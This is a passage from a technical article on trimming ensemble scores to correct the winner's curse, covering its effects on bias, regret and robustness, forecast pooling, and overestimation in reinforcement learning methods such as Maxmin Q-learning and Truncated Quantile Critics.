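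With two options, discarding the highest score nearly removes the overstatement, but only because the offset happens to be about as large as the selection effect. The offset is 0.29 in every column, while the selection effect grows with the number of options. Trimming therefore removes nearly two fifths of the overstatement with ten options and less than a quarter with a hundred. Going from ten options to a hundred adds about as much overstatement with trimming as without it.

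With ten options, subtracting 0.29 from every option's plain average would overstate the winner's value by 0.40, slightly less than the 0.42 from trimming. The difference arises because trimming deducts less from an option whose five scores happen to lie close together, which makes that option more likely to win. The winner's deduction therefore averages only about 0.24.

### An offset that ignores the options

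The offset also stays the same however far apart the options' true values are, but the selection effect shrinks as the gap grows. When two options differ by 0.5, the winner's plain average of five scores is too high by 0.18, and discarding the top score makes it too low by 0.09. When one option is so much better that it always wins, there is no selection effect, and the trimmed score is too low by the full 0.29.

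Discarding more scores increases the offset. The next table gives the offset for each t with five members, and the number of equally good options at which the selection effect would cancel it. These values are also direct calculations.

| Scores discarded | Trim offset | Standard deviation of the trimmed score | Number of options at which overstatement averages zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.447 | 1 |
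| 1 | 0.29 | 0.464 | between 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.495 | between 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.549 | about 10 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.669 | about 20 |

A chooser who knew the number of options, their true values and the size of the errors could pick t to make the winner's score about right, but could also calculate the overstatement directly and subtract it. If the number of options rises from ten to a hundred, a t chosen for ten will leave the winner's score too high.

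Adding members doesn't solve this either. The offset from discarding a single score falls from 0.29 with five members to 0.17 with ten and 0.10 with twenty. But the offset from discarding the top fifth rises slightly, from 0.29 with five members to 0.33 with twenty, and approaches 0.35. The selection effect shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of members. With ten equally good options, discarding the top fifth therefore makes the winner's estimate too high by 0.42 with five members, nearly unbiased with twenty, and too low by 0.19 with a hundred. The plain average of a hundred members is too high by only 0.15, so trimming makes the estimate slightly worse.

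Liu and Roberts make a related distinction for two-sided trimming, which discards equal numbers of high and low scores. In the theorem they use for errors with finite variance, the number of discarded scores depends on how much confidence the user wants, not on the number of evaluations. The discarded share therefore goes to zero as evaluations accumulate, and the trimmed average converges on the true mean. If the discarded share is fixed instead, the trimmed average may converge on a different value.

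The direction of these effects doesn't depend on the errors being normal. In *Aggressive Q-Learning with Ensembles*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) use the same rule in a reinforcement learning method, where a program learns by estimating what its possible actions are worth. They assume only that the errors are independent, average zero and come from one distribution. They prove that neither discarding one more score nor adding a member while retaining the same number of scores ever raises the average gap between the winning score and the best true value.

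The proof applies to each option separately. Discarding one more of the highest scores cannot raise the average of the rest. If a new member joins and the number of retained scores stays fixed, the new score is either discarded, which leaves the average unchanged, or replaces a retained score that is at least as high. Neither change can therefore raise any option's trimmed score, so the highest trimmed score cannot rise either. Wu and colleagues also show that if the errors have an upper limit, a large enough ensemble with enough trimming makes the gap negative.

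These results compare the winning score with the best true value. The difference equals the overstatement only when the options are equally good. The results do not establish how much trimming would bring this difference to zero, since that depends on the distribution of the errors. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on the bias that depend on both the ensemble size and the error distributions. Its method adjusts the ensemble size during learning because the errors change and a fixed size would not keep the bias near zero.

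### Shared error

The calculations so far assume that members err independently. Shared error moves all J scores for an option together, so it cancels out of T − A and has no effect on the deduction, but it still affects which option wins.

If ρ is again the shared fraction of the error variance, the member-specific errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ). The trim offset for five members and one discarded score is therefore 0.291 × √(1 − ρ), or 0.206 at ρ = 0.5. This offset shrinks as ρ rises, while the selection effect grows because averaging removes less of the error. The table gives direct calculations for ten equally good options.

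| Correlation ρ | Plain average | Highest score discarded | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 0.09 |

Trimming thus reduces the overstatement least when the overstatement is greatest. At ρ = 0.5, discarding the highest of five scores leaves some overstatement even with two options, where it falls from 0.44 to 0.23. If all the error is shared, each option's five scores are identical, so discarding one has no effect.

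More severe trimming has the same weakness. With ten options, taking the lowest of five scores makes the winner's estimate 0.19 too low when errors are independent, but about 0.47 too high when ρ = 0.5. A chooser who assumes members' errors are independent when setting the amount of trimming may therefore believe the estimate is cautious when it is still well above the true value.

If all five analysts underestimate the cost of deep-water drilling, their scores for a deep-water plan may agree closely. The deduction is then small, however wrong the scores are, and the chooser has no warning of the error.

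### Keeping only the lowest score

The most severe form of trimming discards all but the lowest score. The chooser then picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, use this rule in reinforcement learning and give an exact formula for its bias. They assume that all options have the same true value and that the errors are independent and uniform between −τ and τ, so that every error in that range is equally likely. Leaving out a factor that discounts future rewards, the average overstatement with K options and J members is

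τ(1 − 2q), where q = [1/(1 + 1/J)] × [2/(2 + 1/J)] × … × [K/(K + 1/J)].

Here q is the average distance of the winner's score from the top of the range, as a share of the range's width, 2τ. To derive it, pick a level that has a fraction y of the range above it. One score exceeds this level with probability y, and the lowest of J scores exceeds it with probability y^J. The lowest scores of all K options fall below it with probability (1 − y^J)^K. Averaging this over all levels gives

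q = ∫ (1 − y^J)^K dy, with y running from 0 to 1,

and this integral equals the product above.

With one member, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × K/(K + 1) = 1/(K + 1), and the overstatement is τ(K − 1)/(K + 1). This is the ordinary winner's curse for uniform errors. As J grows, every factor approaches 1, so q approaches 1 and the overstatement approaches −τ. With a very large ensemble, each option's lowest score is close to the bottom of the range, however many options there are.

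The overstatement is zero when q = 1/2, but J has to be a whole number, and usually no whole number gives exactly that value. The table, calculated from the formula, shows the last ensemble size that leaves the winner's score too high and the first that makes it too low.

| Options | Last size with a positive overstatement | First size with a negative overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 member: 0.33τ | 2 members: −0.07τ |
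| 8 | 3 members: 0.13τ | 4 members: −0.06τ |
| 100 | 7 members: 0.03τ | 8 members: −0.06τ |

In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) criticise taking the minimum because its effect can be adjusted only by adding or removing whole scores. They also object that it wastes information by ignoring every estimate except one. Discarding only the highest scores allows finer adjustment and uses more of the ensemble.

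A simple count explains why the required number of members grows so slowly. Suppose the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. An option's lowest score is above its true value only if all J errors are positive, which has probability 1/2^J. With K equally good options, the winner's score is too low only if this happens for none of them, so the chance that it is too low is

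(1 − 1/2^J)^K.

With J members and K options, the chance that the winner's estimate is too high reaches one half when K is about 0.69 × 2^J. Each extra member therefore roughly doubles the number of options needed to reach that point, which is about 22 for five members. The average error need not be zero at the same number of options, but the two points are close. For five members, the average error crosses zero at about 20 options with either uniform or normal errors.

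By the same count, when an ensemble of five members is used to choose among ten options, the winner's score is too low 73% of the time. With a hundred options and the same five members, it is too low only 4% of the time.

The theorem's result on variance depends more heavily on uniform errors. Lan and colleagues show that the lowest of J uniform errors has variance

4Jτ²/((J + 1)²(J + 2)).

With uniform errors, the plain average has variance τ²/(3J), and the lowest score varies less than the average once there are eight or more members. This is because uniform errors have a hard lower limit, and the lowest scores cluster just above it. Normal errors have no such limit, and with eight members the lowest score has a variance of about 0.37, three times the plain average's 0.125. Applying the uniform result to normal errors would therefore greatly underestimate the noise that this rule adds.

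### Other rules called trimming

Several other procedures discard extreme scores, members or options, and they have different effects on the winner's estimate.

Two-sided trimming discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, and the median discards all but the middle one or two. If the errors are symmetric, the effects of discarding high and low scores cancel on average, so neither rule has an offset. When errors are normal, both rules are noisier than the plain average, which increases the overstatement. With five members and ten options, the overstatement is 0.69 for the plain average, 0.73 after discarding the highest and lowest scores, and 0.82 with the median. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, both rules left a larger positive bias than discarding only the highest scores did.

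Two-sided trimming is usually meant to limit the effect of wildly wrong scores. Liu and Roberts consider evaluations that return the true value exactly when they succeed and a fixed, meaningless value when they fail. If the share discarded at each end is larger than the probability of failure, the probability that the trimmed average recovers the true value approaches 1 exponentially as evaluations are added. The median recovers the true value whenever fewer than half of the evaluations fail. In their experiments, Liu and Roberts discarded 10% of the scores at each end with a failure probability of 20%, so the guarantee for trimming did not apply.

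The median is also offset if the errors are skewed. When errors have a long upper tail, their median is usually below their mean, so the median of a large ensemble converges to a value below the true one. If every option has the same error distribution, the offset is the same for all of them and doesn't change their ranking.

Instead of dropping individual scores, a chooser can drop the whole member whose scores are highest on average across all the options. With ten options and five members, this lowers the overstatement only from 0.69 to 0.68. A member's average over ten options varies much less than a single score, so the highest member average is only slightly too high, and dropping that member lowers the remaining average by 0.09. Having four members instead of five raises the selection effect by 0.08, which nearly cancels that reduction. With a hundred options, the increase is larger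 than the reduction, and the overstatement rises from 1.12 to 1.22.

Dropping a member makes more sense if that member is biased. If one of five members scores every option 5 points too high, it raises every average by 1 point. Dropping it removes that excess, which improves the estimate but not the choice.

*Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* (2026) describes a method that drops whole ensemble members to estimate one storm's path, rather than to choose the highest of several scores. Each member is a forecast of that path. The method ranks the paths by their distance from the ensemble's median and mean positions, with extra weight on the period from 72 to 144 hours ahead, when the paths tend to separate most. It then removes the most distant paths and averages the rest. A path can be distant in any direction, so the method has no counterpart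 to the downward offset from discarding high scores.

If each member supplies several estimates for an option, the chooser can trim each member's estimates separately or pool them first. Suppose one member gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives 6, 7, 8 and 9. Discarding the highest estimate from each leaves an average of 4.5. Discarding the two highest from the pool removes the 8 and the 9, both from the second member, and leaves an average of 3.83. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that pooling gives more protection against a single member that badly overestimates, while separate trimming treats all members alike.

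In this method, the numbers represent the range of outcomes an action might produce, so an action with variable results gets a larger deduction even if its average result is known exactly. The deduction in that case partly reflects real variation in outcomes, which produces no winner's curse unless it also makes the estimate of the average less accurate.

Finally, a chooser could discard the top-scoring option and take the runner-up. The runner-up's score is also inflated by selection. With ten equally good options and the plain average of five members, it is too high by 0.45. With a hundred options, it is too high by 0.96, a larger overestimate than the winner's when each option's highest score is discarded. If one option is clearly better than all the others, this rule discards it.

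## When discarding high scores improves the choice and when it worsens it

Regret depends only on which option is chosen, so trimming reduces it only when it changes the choice to a better option. How often that happens depends on whether the errors have the same spread for every option and on how common very large errors are.

### Errors of equal spread

Suppose two options differ by 0.5 in true value and five members score both, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Discarding each option's highest score raises the variance of its combined score by about 8%. By direct calculation, the chance of picking the worse option rises from 21.5% to 22.3%. Trimming switches the choice from the better option to the worse one in 3.6% of decisions and from the worse to the better in 2.8%.

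When errors are normal with equal spread, the amount by which discarding high scores lowers an option's average is independent of that average, so any switch it causes from one option to the other is random. The option with the higher average is more often the better one, even when the two averages are close. Random switches therefore overturn more right choices than wrong ones.

Berman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about corrections to experimental results. They simulated experiments in which the treatments differed by 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome. To minimise regret, they recommend choosing by the uncorrected averages throughout that range, because this method uses the whole data set to find the best treatment.

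### Trimming as a penalty on spread

If the members' errors are more spread out on some options than on others, the deductions from trimming are no longer random. They grow in proportion to the spread, so trimming penalises options on which the members disagree, whether or not their averages are too high.

A chooser can also apply such a penalty directly, by scoring each option as

mean − β × standard deviation of the members' scores,

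where β sets the size of the penalty. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, give this formula for reinforcement learning and note that β = 1 is the same as taking the lower of two scores. Each of two scores lies half their difference from the mean, and that half-difference is also their standard deviation (dividing by J). Subtracting it from the mean leaves the lower score, which is what discarding the higher one does.

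With five members, discarding the highest score deducts as much on average as the formula with β = 0.31 and a sample standard deviation that divides by J − 1. The two deductions can still differ considerably for a particular option. For example, the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 have the same mean and standard deviation as −1, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the formula deducts 1.1 from both options. Trimming deducts 1.5 from the first and 0.75 from the second, because it penalises an isolated high score more than an isolated low one. With normal errors of equal spread, the formula adds slightly less noise than trimming, raising the variance about 6% above that of the plain mean.

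A penalty on disagreement doesn't reliably help in practice. Nauman and colleagues tested more than 60 reinforcement learning programs on 14 simulated tasks, mostly involving movement or handling objects. Pessimistic scoring often lowered performance in programs that already used general methods to stabilise their neural networks. One method that adjusts β during learning was an exception, particularly on one of the two groups of tasks. These programs also learn from their own penalised scores, so the results don't isolate the effect of a penalty on a single choice.

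### A certain option against a noisy one

The penalty can reduce or increase regret, as a choice between two options shows. The chooser knows the value of one option exactly, and five ensemble members score the other with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The table gives the average regret, calculated directly, when the known option is better by 0.2 and when the noisily scored option is better by 0.2.

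| Rule for the noisy option | Certain option better | Noisy option better | Average of the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Highest and lowest scores discarded | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Highest score discarded | 0.029 | 0.115 | 0.072 |
| Lowest score only | 0.003 | 0.187 | 0.095 |

The plain average leads to the wrong choice 33% of the time, whether the certain option or the noisy one is better. Discarding the highest score reduces this to 15% when the certain option is better but raises it to 58% when the noisy option is better. The error rate rises in the second case because discarding the highest score lowers the noisy option's estimate by 0.29 on average, which is more than its advantage of 0.2.

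The loss in the second case is larger than the gain in the first. Discarding the highest score therefore lowers average regret only if the certain option is better at least 58% of the time. That may be true when new drugs are compared with an established treatment, or when a firm considers changes to a product it has already tuned carefully. In these cases the chooser has a reason to favour the certain option before seeing any scores, and trimming also makes them more likely to choose it.

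The trade-off changes when there are many noisy options. Suppose there are ten, each worth 0.2 less than a single certain option. At least one of the ten will probably average higher than the certain option by luck, so choosing by the plain average picks a noisy option 98% of the time. Choosing by the trimmed average still picks one 79% of the time, and regret falls only from 0.196 to 0.158. If the ten are each worth 0.2 more than the certain option, trimming adds almost no regret, because at least one of them nearly always scores above the certain option even after trimming lowers its score. If both cases are equally likely, trimming lowers average regret from 0.098 to 0.080.

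A stronger penalty works better still with ten noisy options. Choosing the option with the highest minimum score selects a noisy option only 12% of the time when the noisy options are worse, and average regret over the two cases falls to 0.063. With one noisy option, the same rule gives the highest average regret in the table. With a hundred noisy options, discarding only the highest score makes little difference, because one of them almost always wins whether they are better or worse. The best amount of trimming therefore depends on the number of options, as it does when correcting the winner's estimate.

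### Rare large errors

Trimming is much more useful when a few scores are far too high. Suppose five members each score ten options, and each score has an independent 2% chance of an upward error so large that even a fifth of it lifts an option above all the others. With the plain average, such an error determines the winner 64% of the time. If these errors are unrelated to true value, the choice in those cases is more or less random.

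Discarding an option's highest score removes a huge error if only one of its five scores has one. Two or more scores have huge errors in about one option in 260, so the chance that any of ten options keeps a huge error is 3.8%. Trimming also adds a little noise, but this worsens the choice much less than removing the errors improves it.

The protection weakens as the chooser examines more options. By direct calculation, the chance that at least one option has two or more huge errors is 32% among 100 options and 98% among 1,000. Discarding more scores raises the number of options at which this problem becomes likely, as the next table shows.

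| Scores discarded out of five | Options that keep a huge error | Number of options at which the chance of finding one reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 in 260 | 180 |
| 2 | 1 in 12,900 | 8,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1.3 million | 880,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 310 million | 220 million |

If p is the chance of a huge error on one score, the chance that an option keeps one after t discards is roughly

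C(J, t + 1) × p^(t+1),

where C(J, t + 1) is the number of ways to choose t + 1 members out of J. Multiplying this by the number of options gives the expected number that still have a huge error. For any fixed number of discards, a long enough search will find an option on which t + 1 members err together. That option then wins because its trimmed score is still far too high.

These figures also depend on the members erring independently. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), on combining language models' forecasts, cites evidence that those from the most advanced models can be highly correlated. Suppose each score still has a 2% chance of a huge error, but a quarter of that chance comes from flaws that mislead all five members at once. One option in 200 then has five inflated scores, so even taking the lowest doesn't help. The chance of at least one such option is 39% among 100 options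 and 99% among 1,000, whereas taking the lowest score was enough for millions of options when errors were independent.

Huge downward errors do less harm to the choice than huge upward ones. A downward error matters only if it hits the option that would otherwise have won. With five members and a 2% error rate, the chance of that is about 10%. An upward error on any option can decide the winner, and with a hundred options and the same error rate, at least one of the 500 scores has an upward error more than 99.99% of the time. A chooser with many options and few members therefore has good reason to protect against high errors first.

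Discarding high scores can also throw away good information. If only one of five geologists has seen the seismic survey of a tract, that geologist's high score may be the most accurate of the five. Trimming works best if the chooser has reason to think that isolated high scores are usually mistakes, for example because earlier checks traced such scores to faulty data.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown value is a standard measure of this kind of protection in robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are badly wrong. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, defines it as the smallest fraction of the observations that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can push the estimate beyond any limit. This fraction is 1/n for the average of n observations and (m + 1)/n for an average that omits the m lowest and m highest. It is about one half for the median, which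 is the most possible for any estimator that increases by c when c is added to every observation.

The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) define the breakdown point by how many corrupted observations an estimator can withstand, rather than how many are needed to break it. Under that definition, the average, the lowest score and the highest score all have a breakdown point of zero. A single very low score can ruin the lowest-score rule, even though the rule can withstand four very high scores out of five.

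By the usual definition, discarding only high scores is no more robust than plain averaging. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, allow different numbers of discards at the two ends and point out that corrupted scores can push the result to infinity if they outnumber the discards at either end. A chooser who worries only about upward errors can use a narrower measure that counts only those errors. It takes t + 1 upward errors to push an average that omits the t highest scores to infinity.

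A breakdown value applies to a single set of observations, but a chooser has a separate set for each option. If even one option in a thousand has enough corrupted scores to break its estimate, that option will probably be chosen. A breakdown value high enough for estimating a single quantity can therefore be too low when there are many options.

Trimming protects against a single huge error better than a penalty on the standard deviation does. Suppose one of five scores is 100 too high and the other errors are negligible. Trimming removes the error. Without trimming, the average rises by 20 and the sample standard deviation by about 45, so a penalty with β = 0.31 still leaves the option about 6 points too high. With β above 0.45, the penalty grows faster than the average, so the huge error lowers the option's score instead.

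One of Rousseeuw's examples shows a related weakness of the standard deviation. Nine people have log incomes between 9.52 and 10.47, and a tenth has 15.21. The outlier raises the average from 9.97 to 10.49 and the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68, but barely changes the median, which is 9.98 with the outlier included. A common rule flags observations more than three standard deviations from the mean. It misses the tenth income, which is only 2.8 standard deviations away because it inflates the standard deviation itself.

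### Trimming both ends for accuracy

Most of the evidence for trimming in robust statistics and forecasting comes from two-sided trimming, which discards both high and low values. Two-sided trimming aims to make an estimate more accurate, and it doesn't bias the estimate when errors are symmetric. In the comparison of a certain and a noisy option, it left regret almost unchanged, at 0.067 in both cases. Discarding only high scores makes the estimate more cautious, and can do so by making it less accurate. Evidence that two-sided trimming improves accuracy is therefore of little use in judging whether one-sided trimming improves choices.

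Two-sided trimming can greatly improve efficiency when data are contaminated. According to the survey *Robust Estimation*, when a tenth of the observations in its model are contaminated, the untrimmed average is only about 70% as efficient as the best estimator. With 6% trimming, the average stays above about 95% efficiency over the whole range of contamination considered. With normal errors and only five members, discarding one score from each end raises the variance by about 14%, so small ensembles lose more precision for the same protection.

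Heavy tails matter especially when there are many options. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, compare the errors that different estimators can guarantee when the only assumption is a finite variance σ². If the guarantee may fail with probability δ, the error for the plain average of N observations is of order σ/√(δN). For a suitable trimmed mean, it is of order

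σ√(log(2/δ)/N).

A chooser who wants a 95% chance that every estimate is within its limit can allow a failure probability of 0.05 with one option, but only 0.00005 for each of a thousand. Ignoring constants and the common factor σ/√N, this raises the plain average's limit from 4.5 to 141 and the trimmed mean's from 1.9 to 3.3. For heavy-tailed errors, two-sided trimming can therefore slow the growth of the overstatement as the chooser compares more options.

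This guarantee requires far more than five members. In the version that Oliveira and colleagues prove, a failure probability of 0.05 requires at least 63 members, with five scores discarded from each end. For a thousand options, it requires at least 144 members, with 12 scores discarded from each end. The scores for an option must also be independent draws centred on its true value, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors that all members share.

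The amount of trimming must also account for how many scores are corrupted. Lugosi and Mendelson let an adversary change a fraction η of the observations. They show that no estimator can then guarantee an error below a constant times σ√η, however many observations there are, and that a version of the trimmed mean comes close to the best possible guarantee. Choosing how much to trim requires an upper limit on η. If the uncorrupted data are exactly normal, trimming is not the best method even with contamination, according to results cited in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025).

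### Trimmed forecasts

Forecasters sometimes trim a group's forecasts to correct the group's stated uncertainty. A linear opinion pool averages the probability distributions that several forecasters give for the same quantity. The pool's variance is the average of the distributions' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five forecasters each give a standard deviation of 1, with means of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The average variance is 1 and the variance of the means is 2, so the pool's variance is 3.

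Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, argue that this extra variance makes the pool underconfident when the forecasters' means are far apart. The pool's intervals are too wide, so the outcome falls inside them more often than their stated probability. They propose exterior trimming, which removes forecasts with very low or very high means. In the example, removing the outer two forecasts reduces the pool's variance from 3 to 1.67 and leaves its mean at 0.

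If the forecasters are individually overconfident and mostly agree, the pool's intervals are too narrow, and Jose and colleagues suggest interior trimming, which removes the middle forecasts. Removing the middle forecast in the example raises the variance to 3.5, again without changing the mean. In surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe, they found that trimmed pools can outperform the untrimmed pool. Changing only the pool's width would not affect a choice based on the options' means.

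A forecaster can also trim forecasts separately at each quantile, as in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020), so the average might exclude a model's forecast at the 95th percentile but include it at the median.

*Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* applies trimming to random forests, which pool the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. In its theoretical model, prediction intervals from the mean forecast contain the outcome too often and those from the median too rarely. A trimmed average lies between the two. On several well-known data sets, trimming made the forests' predictions significantly more accurate.

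When extreme forecasts add little error, trimming them makes little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten probability forecasts from a language-model system for each question. The plain average had a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.1140, and discarding the highest and lowest forecasts changed it to 0.1142. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one of ten forecasts can move the average by at most 0.1.

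In other forecasting work, trimming means removing whole forecasters. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, choose which forecasters to keep based on their robustness, accuracy and diversity. They report that their method generally forecast better than the alternatives they tested. They also note that simple averages often beat more sophisticated combinations, usually because the sophisticated ones have to estimate weights from limited data.

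Past results can also show whether trimming one side is justified. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, combined up to 90 methods for forecasting large losses on six stock market indices. They tried symmetric and one-sided trimming, and chose how much to trim based on each rule's accuracy over the previous 1,800 trading days. Trimmed averages did particularly well with the full pool, but combining six deliberately varied methods, weighted by past performance, gave the best overall results. Forecasters can observe the market return every day, whatever they predicted, but someone choosing among options usually learns only the value of the one they chose, so a similar test of trimming would require trying some of the rejected options too.

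## Trimmed value estimates in reinforcement learning

Several of the rules that discard high scores come from reinforcement learning, where a program uses its estimate for the winning action to train its other estimates. Overstatement can therefore spread from one estimate to the next, and an offset shared by all actions, which wouldn't change a single choice, can affect which action wins.

### Targets built from estimates

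At each step the program is in some state, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. The value of an action is the expected total reward if the program takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward n steps ahead counting as γ^n times its size, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

Waiting to observe each total would be slow, so Q-learning, one of the most popular methods, updates its estimates after every step. It moves the value of the action it has just taken a little way towards a learning target,

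reward + γ × (highest estimated value in the next state).

The second term contains the highest of a set of noisy estimates, so it is too high on average. Thrun and Schwartz described this overestimation in 1993 and, according to Kuznetsov and colleagues, explained it with Jensen's inequality. The same argument applies to a single choice.

The excess then becomes part of the target for the action that led to that state, and later for the action before that. Suppose taking the highest estimate adds b to each target on average, before discounting. The last action of an episode has no next state, so its value has no excess. The value of the action before it is too high by γb, the one before that by γb + γ²b, and so on. In a task that never ends, the total excess is γb/(1 − γ), which is 19b for γ = 0.95 and 99b for γ = 0.99.

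This build-up means that equal offsets no longer cancel. Suppose one route to a goal takes two steps and another takes twenty. With γ = 0.95, the value of the first step is too high by 0.95b on the short route and by 11.8b on the long one. The agent can therefore choose the long route when the short one is better, even though the selection effect is the same in every state. If trimming deducts c at each step, the remaining error b − c builds up in the same way, so deducting too much favours routes that end early. With γ = 0.99, a deduction that is too large by 0.01 makes values almost 1 too low in a task that never ends.

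Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) give an example on a grid of nine squares in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*. Every step gives a reward of either −12 or +10, averaging −1, until the program reaches a goal with a reward of 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the starting position is worth about 0.36, but Q-learning estimated its value at about 14.75, as if wandering around the grid gained reward on average.

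Overestimation can occur even when rewards aren't random. In a second test, a neural network learned to balance a pole on a cart, with a fixed reward for each step. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the starting state was worth about 181, and the network overestimated this by 1,459. Its estimate exceeded even the value of an endless episode, which is 1,000. Lowering γ to 0.97 cut the overestimate to 3.5 without hurting performance. But a lower γ also gives distant rewards less weight, and Wagenbach and Sabatelli warn that a program with a low γ may not learn the best policy.

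### Averages, minimums and Maxmin

One early remedy for overestimation was to average several value estimates in the target. Lan and colleagues point out that averaging a finite number of estimates reduces the overestimation but never removes it.

In robot control, the possible actions form a continuous range, so the program can't check them all. Actor-critic methods therefore train two kinds of network. A critic estimates the value of an action, and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Training the actor has much the same effect as taking a maximum, since it steers the actor towards actions that the critic overrates.

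In 2018 Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another widely used method, also takes the lower of two estimates and rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied.

Maxmin Q-learning extends the minimum to any number of estimates. It takes the lowest estimate for each action and uses the action whose lowest estimate is highest, both to compute its target and to choose what to do, apart from occasional random actions. At each step it updates one randomly chosen estimator on a random batch of stored experience. The estimators therefore learn from different samples, which makes their errors closer to independent.

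Adding estimators moves Maxmin's bias from positive to negative, so Lan and colleagues could test which kind of bias helps learning. In their small experiment, the program starts with two choices. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to eight actions, each of which pays a small fixed amount plus noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the program tried each of the eight once and took the reward as its estimate, the best would look 0.78 better than it is. The fixed amount was either positive, so that left was the right choice, or negative. (The paper's text gives its size as 1, but the caption to the results gives 0.1.)

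The results, averaged over 5,000 runs, depended on whether left or right was better. When left was better, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, and Maxmin with two to eight estimators also moved towards it. Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy. When right was better, every method found the best policy, but Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by the versions of Maxmin with the most estimators.

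Overestimation can help because it leads the program to try uncertain actions, and the results correct the estimates. If the program underestimates an action's value, it may never try the action and so never correct the error. Someone who makes only one choice gets no such benefit from overestimation.

Maxmin did better than the other methods when rewards were very noisy. In one test, a program had to drive an underpowered car up a hill in as few steps as possible, with random noise added to a reward that averaged −1 per step. All the methods performed about equally when there was little noise. At the highest noise level, Maxmin remained much more stable than the others. Q-learning and an averaging method failed to reach the top within 5,000 steps, and Double Q-learning still had runs of more than 400 steps after many episodes.

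In tests by Nauman and colleagues, taking the minimum of two critics helped on simulated movement tasks but made performance significantly worse on tasks that involved handling objects. Layer normalisation, a general technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Part of the overestimation may therefore come from unstable training, in which case an ensemble rule would reduce that part without fixing the instability.

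### How Truncated Quantile Critics works

Truncated Quantile Critics, the method that Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced in 2020, trims the estimates in the learning target. Each critic estimates a whole distribution of returns, where a return is the total discounted reward that follows an action. In the main experiments, the method used five critics with 25 numbers each. One training update works as follows:

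1. The program takes a step from its stored experience, consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The actor proposes an action for the next state.
2. Each critic gives 25 estimates for that action, which stand for the 2nd, 6th, 10th and so on up to the 98th percentile of its return.
3. The program pools all 125 estimates and sorts them.
4. It drops the highest ones. Dropping two per critic removes ten of the 125, or 8%, and these can come from any of the critics.
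5. It multiplies each of the remaining 115 by the discount factor and adds the reward, which gives 115 targets. As in SAC, it also includes a term that rewards varied actions.
6. It adjusts every critic's 25 estimates for the original action to fit all 115 targets.
7. It trains the actor to choose actions with a high average over all 125 estimates, without dropping any.

The sixth step uses quantile regression. For the 98th percentile, this method penalizes an estimate that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles at a level above about 98% of the targets.

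The actor maximises the untrimmed average because the critics have already learned from trimmed targets, and trimming again would apply the deduction twice. The method therefore differs from a rule that picks the option with the highest trimmed average. Its results are better evidence about trimming training targets than about choosing by a trimmed score.

Trimming also penalises actions with variable returns, because each critic's 25 estimates reflect real variation in returns as well as error. If returns are normally distributed and all five critics represent the distribution exactly, dropping two estimates per critic lowers the average by 0.16 standard deviations of the return, and dropping five lowers it by 0.34 (both by direct calculation).

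Suppose one action leads to a state with a guaranteed return of 10, and another leads to a state whose return averages 10.5 with a standard deviation of 5. With perfect critics and two estimates dropped per critic, the second state's value in the target is only 9.7. If the immediate rewards are equal, the actor learns to prefer the first action, although the second has the higher average return. Randomness in the immediate reward isn't penalized, because the program adds that reward after trimming.

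Kuznetsov and colleagues see the larger deduction for variable returns as an advantage, since high variance can also increase the overestimate. That makes sense if the critics are least accurate where returns vary most. But they add that little is known about how randomness in outcomes relates to overestimation.

### Tests of the trimmed target

They first compared trimming with averaging and taking the minimum on a task with only one state, where they could calculate the true values. The program chose a number between −1 and 1 and received a noisy reward. The average reward was highest when the number was about 0.31, with lower peaks elsewhere. The program had only 50 stored rewards to learn from, and γ was 0.99, so errors in the target could build up considerably.

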